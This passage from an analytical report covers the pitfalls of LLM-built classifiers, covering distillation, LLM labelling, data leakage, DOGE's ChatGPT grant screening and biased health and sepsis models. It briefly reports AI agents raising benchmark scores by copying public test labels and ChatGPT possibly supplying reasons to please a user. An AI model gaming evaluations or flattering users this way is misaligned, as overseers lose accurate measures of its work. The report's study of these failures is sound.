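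An operator can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by running both on known violations and counting those that both miss. If the marketplace tests 200 violations and each model misses 20, about two shared misses would be expected if the errors were independent. Nine or ten would show that the second model catches far fewer of the first model's misses than its own error rate suggests. A check that uses other evidence, such as buyer complaints or the seller's payment history, is more likely to catch what a text model misses, as is a moderator who reads a random sample of the listings that went online.

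### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Separate companies also share errors when they use the same classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms have relied on very few classifiers to find previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. An image that one of these classifiers misses could get past every platform that uses it. The developers had not published error rates, so platforms could not tell which classifier was better or what weaknesses each had.

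OpenAI released a classifier for this one purpose on 16 November 2026, with a model card, which describes how the model works and how well it performs. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such images, helped to train and evaluate it. The classifier is free, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must apply and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

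OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to about 38%. Reviewers would see far fewer harmless images, and fewer innocent users would come under suspicion. But the estimate compares two of OpenAI's own tools, so it does not show whether a narrow classifier is better than a general LLM. It also does not show how many abusive images both tools miss.

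Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports one result from each. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier, so it cannot be compared with the other two.

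OpenAI (2026) published a model card that gives outsiders more to examine. The card defines the categories, describes the model's architecture and intended uses, gives basic details of the data, and lists known limitations. It also reports the trade-off between precision and recall, which helps a platform choose a threshold and decide which images need human review.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the card's breakdown by estimated age, race and sex shows that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Other developers publish no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

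Publishing a card like this is easier for a classifier with a fixed purpose, because every customer uses the same categories. One set of test results is relevant to all of them, even if their images differ. A prompted classifier's error rates depend on each customer's policy and wording, so no card from the LLM's developer can cover them all.

Outsiders still have to trust the figures in the card because they cannot repeat the evaluation. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI worked with NCMEC's data under controlled access. A platform that adopts the classifier can check precision by reviewing its own flags, but to check recall for each group it would need a set of confirmed abuse images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold.

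## Classifiers, rules and training labels made by a language model

Hidden instructions, slow responses and changing verdicts are problems mainly when an LLM classifies every item. A component built by an LLM can avoid them by running without it. In Explosion's version of this design, the developer builds a prototype with an LLM, labels some test data by hand, has the LLM label a larger training set, and trains a small model on that set. The LLM can also write rules or the training code. But any mistake made while building the component remains in it, and each step can introduce a different kind of hidden mistake.

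### Categories that nobody defined

If a developer asks an LLM to label "scams", the labels depend on the LLM's interpretation of the word, which may differ from the company's. The same can happen with Thumbtack's "handyman" category.

In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), eight models each wrote a set of categories for the same 668 interviews. The sets differed in how finely they divided the answers. Each model was highly consistent with itself but agreed much less with the others. Running the same LLM twice is therefore a poor test of a definition, because the LLM can apply a wrong definition consistently.

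A list of labels can also be incomplete. PayPal's in-house model must put every coding session into one of eight domains, with no option for "other". In a sample of 500 sessions, 27.6% of the stored labels belonged to six older categories that the new list leaves out, according to Weng and colleagues.

Explosion notes that developers often discover how vague their ideas are when they start to label test data. If a moderator at the marketplace labels 200 listings by hand, they will soon find one that offers a discount for cash on collection and have to decide whether it breaks the rule. Nobody has to make that decision if the LLM labels everything.

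### A student that agrees with its teacher

Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers is called distillation. The large model is the teacher and the small one the student. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 test listings as "violation" or "ordinary" and gets 900 right. The student gives the same label as the teacher on 980 of them, so a test against the teacher's labels reports 98%. The student's true accuracy depends on where the 20 disagreements fall:

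| The 20 disagreements | Listings the student gets right | True accuracy | Score against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All where the teacher was right | 900 − 20 = 880 | 88% | 98% |
| 18 where it was right, 2 where it was wrong | 900 − 18 + 2 = 884 | 88.4% | 98% |
| All where the teacher was wrong | 900 + 20 = 920 | 92% | 98% |

A student that disagrees with a wrong teacher must be right if there are only two labels, but with more labels it could choose a different wrong label, so it could reach at most 92%. The reported 98% is six to ten percentage points too high in every case.

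A test of this kind also penalises a student for improving on its teacher. A perfect student would correct all 100 of the teacher's errors and score only 90%, while an exact copy of the teacher would score 100%.

The remedy is to test the student on labels that the teacher did not produce. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) did this for a small safety classifier, explaining that otherwise "every reported score would measure agreement with the teacher". A hundred human labels are enough to detect a gap the size of the one in the example. If the student gets 90 of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%, which excludes 98%. Detecting smaller gaps takes more labels, and Explosion recommends at least 1,000 to tell 91% from 90%.

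Some projects report only how often a model agrees with an LLM's labels, which does not establish how often it is correct. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) reports that its best student agreed with the teacher on 77.5% of 200 requests. PayPal's small models matched a frontier LLM's labels on 91% to 92.5% of test sessions when asked whether the work was in the company's own field. The same LLM had confirmed which sessions entered the test, and Weng and colleagues warn that this probably left out borderline cases.

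### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

The 98% agreement in the example also shows that the teacher's errors follow a pattern. The teacher made 100 errors and the student disagreed with it only 20 times, so the student repeated at least 80 of those errors. If the teacher had made its errors at random, the student could not have predicted which new listings the teacher would mislabel, and could have agreed with it on only about 90% of them.

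Suppose the training set contains 100 listings that warn buyers not to pay outside the site. If the teacher mislabels one listing in ten at random, about 90 of these warnings still get the correct label, and a student can learn the right answer from the majority. If the teacher instead labels every such warning as a violation, the student learns that warnings are violations, and more training data from the same teacher reinforces the mistake.

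*CHSM8* (2026), which describes styles of play in chess games, shows a student model inheriting its teacher's errors. The teacher's labels contradicted the game data 4.7% of the time, and the student's did so 4.5% of the time. By the project's measure of agreement, the student matched the teacher more closely than a second run of the teacher did. A cleaned version of the model reduced the contradictions to 0.5%, but this kind of cleaning requires something other than the teacher to check the labels against.

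Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared encoders trained on LLM labels with encoders trained on reference labels. The encoders trained on LLM labels were less accurate, varied more between training runs, and stopped improving sooner. Removing uncertain labels and combining several models helped only partly, as one would expect if the LLM is confidently wrong about a whole group of items.

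### Conclusions drawn from LLM labels

Analysts also use LLM labels directly, for example to find out whether new sellers break the rules more often than established ones. Suppose 2% of listings in each group are violations, but the LLM wrongly flags 5% of new sellers' honest listings and 1% of established sellers' because new sellers write less fluently. The LLM would then label about 7% of new sellers' listings and 3% of established sellers' listings as violations, even though the true rates are equal.

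Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels made by LLMs lead to wrong research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference.

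The title refers to an analyst's ability to choose the result by choosing the model and prompt. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. Careful prompting gave little protection. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk because no style was reliably safe, although switching from one wording to another could reverse a conclusion. Even labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time on one task.

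The LLMs in this study date from the time of GPT-4o. Current ones should make fewer errors, but a few errors concentrated in one group can still create a false difference.

A random sample of human labels can correct an estimate:

corrected share = LLM's share on all items + (human share − LLM's share on the checked items)

Suppose an LLM labels 600 of 10,000 listings (6%) as violations. People check a random sample of 500 listings and find 20 violations (4%), while the LLM had labeled 30 of those 500 (6%) as violations. The corrected share is 6% + (4% − 6%) = 4%.

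In this example, the LLM's 10,000 labels make the estimate only slightly more precise. If people and the LLM agreed on 16 of the violations, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the 500 human labels alone. The LLM's labels would help more if it disagreed with people less often.

Baumann and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. When there was no real difference, analyses using only 100 human labels wrongly found one about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for analyses that mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives close to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, at about 20%.

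### Training code that uses information it should not have

Data leakage occurs when a model learns from information it will not have in use, or from the data used to test it. Suppose a coding agent builds the marketplace's classifier from old records and includes the number of buyer complaints as a feature. The classifier will score very well in tests, because fraudulent listings attracted complaints. But a new listing has no complaints when the classifier screens it, so the feature will be useless.

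*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents building models to predict hospital deaths would use features recorded too late for the prediction, such as the length of the patient's stay. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used such a feature in all ten runs when the instructions did not mention timing, and in none of ten when the instructions said to predict at admission. Claude Fable 5.1 did not use one in either condition, but it was tested in a chat window. On synthetic data, one model appeared to have an average precision of 0.45, but this fell to 0.27 without the features recorded too late.

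A simple program without an LLM, which added whichever feature raised the score most, made the same mistake. The cause is therefore the instruction to maximise a score, and a person following that instruction could make the mistake too. Filtering features by name alone failed, but Bao and colleagues fixed the problem with a program that traces each feature to its source and rejects any the hospital recorded too late.

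Some agents also learn from the test answers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of 13 agents on 34 tasks. In 403 runs, an agent raised its score by exploiting public labels, mostly by copying or training on them. Stronger models did this more often, but an explicit instruction mostly prevented it. *SemPipes* (2026) found leakage in several agent-written programs and suggests that the agents reproduced faults common in code from the competition site Kaggle.

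Training and test data can overlap by accident. In PayPal's test, 56 of the 200 test sessions had the same input as training records. Excluding these sessions lowered the small models' scores by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

AI-written training code can also include features that the law or the owner would forbid. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten LLMs to write training code for tasks such as credit scoring. The code used sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age as features in about 88% of cases, compared with about 59% when the researchers asked for if-statements instead. The models were able to leave features out. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of irrelevant attributes such as favourite colour.

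The prompts explicitly allowed the models to use any of the attributes, and all ten models are more than a year old. The result still matters for auditors, because anyone who reads a rule that refuses loans by race will notice the problem, but "race" is easier to miss in training code, where it is one name in a list of columns.

### Rules that fit accidents of the sample

Suppose a developer shows an LLM 50 fraudulent listings, 30 of them from one gang that always mentions a courier. The LLM may write a rule that flags couriers. The rule will do well on these listings, but it will miss fraud by other gangs and flag honest sellers who ship by courier.

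Choosing among many candidates has a similar effect. Suppose an agent writes 20 rule lists, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 500 listings. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 92.5% by luck. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) proposes software that prevents this. Developers can compare candidates on validation data as often as they like, but the program allows only one final test on the remaining data.

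Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, used Claude models to write 66 questions that help a small LLM find methodological errors in scientific code. The results depended heavily on which code the tool checked:

| Code | Result |
|---|---|
| Test files written with the questions | 97.7% accuracy |
| Published code used to refine the questions | 62% precision |
| Published code not used before | 54% precision |

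Part of the drop from 97.7% comes from the switch to precision, which falls when errors are rarer, as they probably are in real code. The difference between 62% and 54% could be due to chance, because the figures are based on only 137 and 74 alarms. Precision was much lower than average for some questions. On the unused code, only 11% of alarms about the training of AI models were correct. An LLM judged whether the alarms on published code were correct, but precision was similar (65%) for one kind of leakage in notebooks that people had labelled.

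### Hidden technical debt

Software engineers call the future cost of a shortcut technical debt. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued from experience at Google that machine learning adds kinds of debt that are hard to see in the code:

- Undeclared users are programs that rely on a model's output without its owner's knowledge. If the marketplace's advertising team starts ranking sellers by their payment scores, retraining the filter could change the rankings without warning.
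- Entanglement means that a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. The paper's phrase for this is "Changing Anything Changes Everything".
- Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. It can make up 95% of a mature system, and it makes the package hard to replace.

Replacing a prompted LLM with a component that an LLM built removes some of this debt and adds some:

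| Debt | What the replacement removes | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a vendor's model | Updates can no longer change verdicts | New labels may need an LLM version that the vendor has retired |
| Glue code | No prompts to assemble or replies to parse | Scripts for labelling and training |
| Entanglement | A developer can change one rule and list the verdicts it affects | An encoder remains entangled |
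| Undeclared users | Nothing | Cheap components mean more outputs for others to use |
| Lost origins | Nothing | Someone has to keep the prompt, the LLM's version and the examples |

Sculley and colleagues recommend freezing a copy of any input that might change, and distillation in effect does this to an LLM. They also warn that frozen copies go out of date.

The origin of a component made by a language model is especially likely to be lost because the finished component works without the prompt that created it. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners, tests or documentation, including odd phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. It adds that prompts are easy to mistake for documentation because they are in plain language. If the person who generated the marketplace's training labels leaves and nobody kept the prompt,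 a successor cannot tell whether the treatment of used cars was company policy or the LLM's guess.

Ownership of classifiers has also become less clear. When training a classifier took a specialist several weeks, the company usually knew whom to ask about it. Kokkodis and colleagues observe that anyone can now propose a machine-learning solution after chatting with an LLM. A component built that way needs a named owner who will see complaints, approve changes and switch it off when it is no longer useful.

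### The reply: read it, test it and keep its versions

Defenders of this design reply that people can read, test and store every version of an LLM-written rule, as they can with any other rule, so the danger lies in skipping that work. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) shows that such checks are practical. An LLM wrote 1,020 machine-learning programs under stated restrictions. Automatic detectors flagged 24 of them, and people confirmed that 22 (2.2% of all the programs) broke the restrictions. The detectors covered only particular faults, so the programs may contain others.

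The reply is strongest for short rule lists. The owner of an encoder can check it only by testing, and a test set that contains no warnings against outside payment will not reveal that the encoder misclassifies them.

Checking with another LLM helps only to some extent. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an LLM from a different vendor review programs eight times each. The LLM caught 30% of the faulty programs that had passed their visible tests, but also flagged 16% of the correct ones. Fixed checks and LLM reviews can complement each other. On 140 faulty data items, a program based on the data's documentation caught 92, the LLM caught 65, and together they caught 112.

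Dong reports that no reviewer in three groups of models flagged 57 of the faulty programs, and that two LLMs judged 44 of these to depend on behaviour the specification had never settled. Likewise, if the marketplace has not decided whether cash on collection counts as outside payment, a reviewer cannot tell whether the rule is right by reading it.

Checking also takes longer as the number of components grows. Explosion suggests two to five hours of hand labelling for each one. If the marketplace's staff generate 40 small classifiers in a week, they would need 80 to 200 hours to label data for testing them, even if writing the classifiers took almost no time.

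## Deployed classifiers that failed

In March 2025, two employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) made a classifier from ChatGPT, a spreadsheet and one question to help choose which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. The employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had no experience of awarding grants. President Trump had set up DOGE that January to cut spending. More than 1,400 NEH grants ended in early April. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026), a federal judge, McMahon, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

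### One question about 1,162 grants

Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. For each grant awarded since January 2021, NEH staff had already rated the connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation.

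Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling exhibit that the museum had described as "inclusive" and for a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts. It answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

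News reports give different figures for how many grants DOGE flagged. Fortune (2026) reported 1,057 of 1,163, or 91%. The descriptions fill rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's spreadsheet, so the correct total is probably 1,162, which is also the figure given by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. Either total gives 91%, but that may not be the rate at which ChatGPT answered "yes", because Fox also marked every grant that NEH staff had flagged as DEI, and the 1,057 may include some of those.

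The often quoted 97% is the share of active grants that DOGE terminated (Cummings, 2026), not the share that ChatGPT flagged. It fits the court's figures of about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists and about 40 spared, since 1,477 / 1,517 is 97%. About 420 of the cancelled grants were therefore not among the 1,057 that ChatGPT flagged. According to TribLive, Fox and Cavanaugh identified hundreds more within two weeks as DEI-related or "wasteful". A "no" from ChatGPT gave little protection. About 105 of the 1,162 grants were not flagged, and even if all 40 spared grants were among them, more than 60 still lost their funding.

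On 1 April, the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reasons showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. DOGE then sent the termination letters under his name.

### The model, the definition, the test and the review

ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and publishing the laws of ancient Rome were related to DEI, though no sensible definition of DEI covers either. Its error rate is unknown, because McMahon picked these examples from the 1,057 to show how incoherent the labels could be, rather than sampling at random. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to satisfy a user who was evidently looking for them, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. Fox could have done so by also asking whether each grant was unrelated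 to DEI and counting how many got a "yes" to both questions.

The question's wording made false alarms more likely, because "at all" set a very low threshold for a yes. Without a definition of DEI, it was also hard to say which answers were wrong. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. McDonald testified that this was not DEI, but Fox testified that it was, because the film focused on "a singular race".

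Testing ChatGPT's answers would have taken little work, because the agency's staff had already rated the grants. Whenever ChatGPT answered "yes" for a grant rated "not applicable", it was contradicting specialists who had access to the full application, while it had received only a few sentences. Reading 50 of these disagreements would probably have exposed the problem, but Fox treated them as discoveries. Another warning sign was that ChatGPT answered "yes" for 91% of the grants.

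There was also no real review of ChatGPT's answers. Fox called them an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant.

A better model, a clear definition of DEI and a proper test would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon ruled that ending grants for their perceived viewpoint violated the First Amendment, that selecting them by traits such as race, religion and sex violated equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end them. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination, but McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and held that the government is responsible for the labels it adopts.

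Fox's readable keyword list was no better than ChatGPT. Before he met the agency's leaders, he searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "gay", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Comparing the list with the law governing the agency would have shown that Congress had expressly included the culture of tribal communities in its mission, but nobody at DOGE appears to have done this. The list was useful later in court because its terms showed that Fox had selected grants by protected characteristics, whereas the court had to infer ChatGPT's criteria from hundreds of written reasons.

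### What the records made possible

The court could reconstruct the process because the record included the prompt and Fox's spreadsheet of descriptions, answers and reasons. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and added about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Even with the full record, no one can repeat the process exactly, since the opinion does not include the version of ChatGPT Fox used.

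ChatGPT's reasons are poor evidence of how it reached its verdicts, because the prompt required it to give the verdict first. Fox copied the reasons word for word into the lists he used to choose grants, so they are strong evidence about the officials' decisions. The letters to grant holders left these reasons out and cited only general grounds, such as the President's agenda, with nothing specific to the project. US lenders, by comparison, must give rejected applicants specific reasons.

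McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, 13 months after DOGE sent them. The order does not require immediate payment. Some of the scholars had taken a year's leave from their jobs to do the work the grants were supposed to fund.

### Veterans' contracts and immigration recruits

DOGE also used an improvised LLM classifier at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, had to help review the department's contracts within 30 days. He finished a first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, according to *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a ProPublica investigation republished by Talking Points Memo.

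The prompts told the model to mark a contract as "munchable" unless it was "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and concluded that neither Lavingia nor the model knew enough to judge which contracts met that test. For example, a contract's text may not show whether maintaining a hospital's boilers directly supports patient care.

The tool also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. That is roughly four pages, so a description of the work on page ten could not affect the label. Truthout reports that the tool also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. The LLM made up the figure, and the error survived because nobody tested for it. Sorting the list by value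 would have shown the same figure a thousand times.

It is less clear how much harm this tool did. Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review", and the department said that its staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the hundreds of cancelled contracts would have survived without the "munchable" label. ProPublica also reported that Lavingia said he would never recommend running his code and following its output, and that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

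Even less is known about a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to sort recruits in autumn 2025. Recruits with police experience could take a four-week online course, while others needed longer training in person. The tool scanned résumés and put people without police experience in the group for former officers, and ICE sent many of them to field offices without proper training. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* bases this account on two sources who spoke to NBC News. The number of recruits affected is unknown, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*.

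None of these reports establishes that the tool used an LLM. NBC's sources said it picked out résumés containing the word "officer", which would include those of compliance officers. Either an LLM or a simple keyword search could make that mistake, so the case is not evidence about LLMs in particular. NBC also reported that ICE began checking résumés by hand after it noticed the error.

Whatever the technology, sending a novice into the field is a much worse error than sending an experienced officer on the long course, because it can endanger people rather than waste a few weeks. ICE could have assigned everyone to the long course by default and let a person approve exceptions after checking the applicant's employment record.

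### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Dedicated models have failed on a larger scale. Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at a large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

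The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against the following year's bills would not have revealed the problem. The target was exactly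 defined, unlike "DEI" in Fox's prompt, but it measured cost instead of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the model had not been trained to predict. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained the model to predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment does not show how many hospitals later received a corrected score.

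Doctors at the hospital could also refer patients to the programme, but their decisions offset only a small part of the bias, far less than changing the training target did. Doctors see patients one at a time, so they can hardly notice that patients in one group need to be sicker than others to reach the same score.

### A sepsis model tested from outside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a threshold within the range that Epic recommended:

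| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's recall was 33% and its precision 12%, for an F1 of 0.18. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model detected, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have improved treatment in at most 7% of all sepsis cases.

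A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model scored a hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without it. Random scores would do this 50% of the time and a perfect model 100%. Epic's model did so 63% of the time, below the 76% to 83% that the company reported in its own documents.

The model was a logistic regression, like the marketplace's payment filter, but hospitals could not inspect its weights because Epic kept the details secret. Wong and colleagues found the fault without the weights, using only the scores and a reliable record of which patients had developed sepsis.

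Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new version also relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Using these orders to predict sepsis is a form of data leakage, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model that relies on them can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor an earlier warning.

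### The cases side by side

| | Humanities grants | VA contracts | ICE recruits | Health risk score | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Prompted LLM and keyword searches | Prompted LLM | Undisclosed "AI tool" | Dedicated model | Dedicated model (logistic regression) |
| Definition | "DEI", with no explanation | Vague: "directly supporting patient care" | Clear: previous police work | Exact but wrong: cost in place of need | Disputed start of sepsis |
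| Test before use | None in the court's account | None reported | None reported | Accurate on cost, which hid the bias | By the vendor, with better results than in Michigan |
| Version | Not named in the opinion | Code and prompts obtained; models "outdated" | Unknown | Commercial product | Commercial product, replaced in 2022 |
| Human review | No meaningful review; acting chair overruled | Several reviews, according to the department | Too late for some recruits | Doctors offset a small part of the bias | Staff had to check each alert |
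| Discovery | Lawsuit | Journalists with the code | Anonymous officials | Researchers with patient records | Researchers with patient records |
| Repair | Court ordered notices withdrawn | Senators requested an investigation | Résumés checked by hand | New target cut the bias by 84% in an experiment | New definition and local training |

The definition was at least partly at fault in every case except perhaps that of the recruits. Training on labelled examples did not prevent this, because the developers of the health score chose a label that was easy to obtain but did not measure what hospitals needed. However, researchers could compare the dedicated models' scores with later outcomes, which allowed them to measure the faults and helped the developers correct the models. No later outcome could show whether a grant project had "really" been DEI, and the court reversed the grant decisions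 without anyone repairing the classifier.

The improvised tools were also much quicker to build than the dedicated models. Lavingia took two days and Fox used a single prompt, so nobody had a chance to object during development. Hospitals had used the dedicated models for years before outsiders published their faults. These models also affected far more people, because each vendor had sold the same model to many hospitals.

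These five cases cannot show which kind of classifier fails more often, because failures that reach a court, a newspaper or a journal are not a random sample. Suppose governments and companies each use 100 tools, and ten in each group fail badly. If lawsuits and reporters expose half of the government failures but only a tenth of the company failures, the public will hear of five government failures and one company failure, although the failure rates are equal.

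The three government tools are not independent examples either, because two came from DOGE and all three were in use within a year under the same administration, which was in a hurry. Fox's keyword list suggests that the same people could have done similar damage without an LLM.

The type of classifier also affects whether anyone discovers a failure. A reporter who obtains a prompt can read and quote it, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues needed the medical records of nearly 50,000 people to expose a biased score. Faults in dedicated models may therefore stay hidden for longer. But a company that uses a prompted classifier and stores neither the prompt nor the answers leaves no record for a reporter or a court to examine. To compare failure rates, researchers would need to test a random sample of classifiers in use, including those nobody has complained about, against reference labels.

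## Systems that combine rules, small models and language models

A company can use different designs for different items. In a cascade, a cheap classifier handles most items and passes the rest to a more expensive model or a person. The marketplace could use a rule list to approve the clearly honest listings, send the doubtful ones to an LLM, and have a moderator read the few that remain unclear.

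### Meta's data classifier

In June 2026, Meta described a cascade, separate from the moderation system discussed earlier, that labels the company's own data, such as database columns, log entries and inputs to machine-learning models. Other programs use the labels to decide how long to keep the data, who may see it and for what purpose. A field's name is often not enough to label it. A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs protection, or the number of seconds a stored copy of a file stays valid, which doesn't.

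The system first collects evidence about the field, including the code that uses it, the team that owns it, and where its data come from and go. It condenses this into a brief that lists the strongest signals for and against a label, with a weight for each. In Meta's example, two signals suggest that a field contains personal data: it belongs to a pipeline that logs users' activity (weight 0.8), and an annotation marks its contents as resembling email addresses (0.9). A third signal, ownership by an infrastructure team, suggests that it does not (0.3).

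The system also masks any field that already contains the answer, such as an older privacy label, because an LLM might otherwise copy it. Rules that the system learns automatically can't use masked fields either.

Next, the system checks its rules. About 85% of requests match one, and that rule assigns the label in a few milliseconds. An LLM reads the brief and labels the other 15%, which takes seconds and roughly 400 times as much computing. Both routes return the same kind of record, with the label, a confidence score, the evidence, the matching rule if there was one, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt.

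People settle uncertain and high-risk cases, and their verdicts become the reference labels. The LLM's labels are not added to that set automatically. Meta also uses a second, larger LLM to judge cases under three different prompts and takes the majority verdict. This is a weaker check than three separate judges, because one model can make the same mistake under all three prompts. Another test removes one piece of evidence at a time, and a person reviews the case if removing a single weak signal changes the label.

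### How a pattern becomes a rule

Meta wants the LLM to do less over time, so the system searches reviewed labels and past decisions for patterns that could become rules. A pattern in a single field becomes a candidate if it matches at least two assets and at least 80% of them share one label. A rule that combines several conditions needs at least ten examples, with at least 95% sharing one label, and it has to hold up on random halves of the data.

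Unreliable patterns can pass these gates by chance. With two examples, 80% purity requires both to have the same label. A pattern that is right half the time would meet this requirement for a given label in one case out of four. With ten examples, 95% purity requires all ten to agree. A pattern that is right 80% of the time would pass in 0.8^10 = 11% of cases, so a search through 1,000 such patterns would produce about 107 candidates.

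The later checks are meant to remove these. Meta tests each candidate rule on reviewed labels that were not used to find it. Rules that pass run in shadow mode, in which the system logs what the rule would have done on live requests but does not act on it. A person then has to approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. Meta can retire a rule if it stops working well.

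### Three faults and one replayed decision

Meta disclosed three faults that show what these checks are for:

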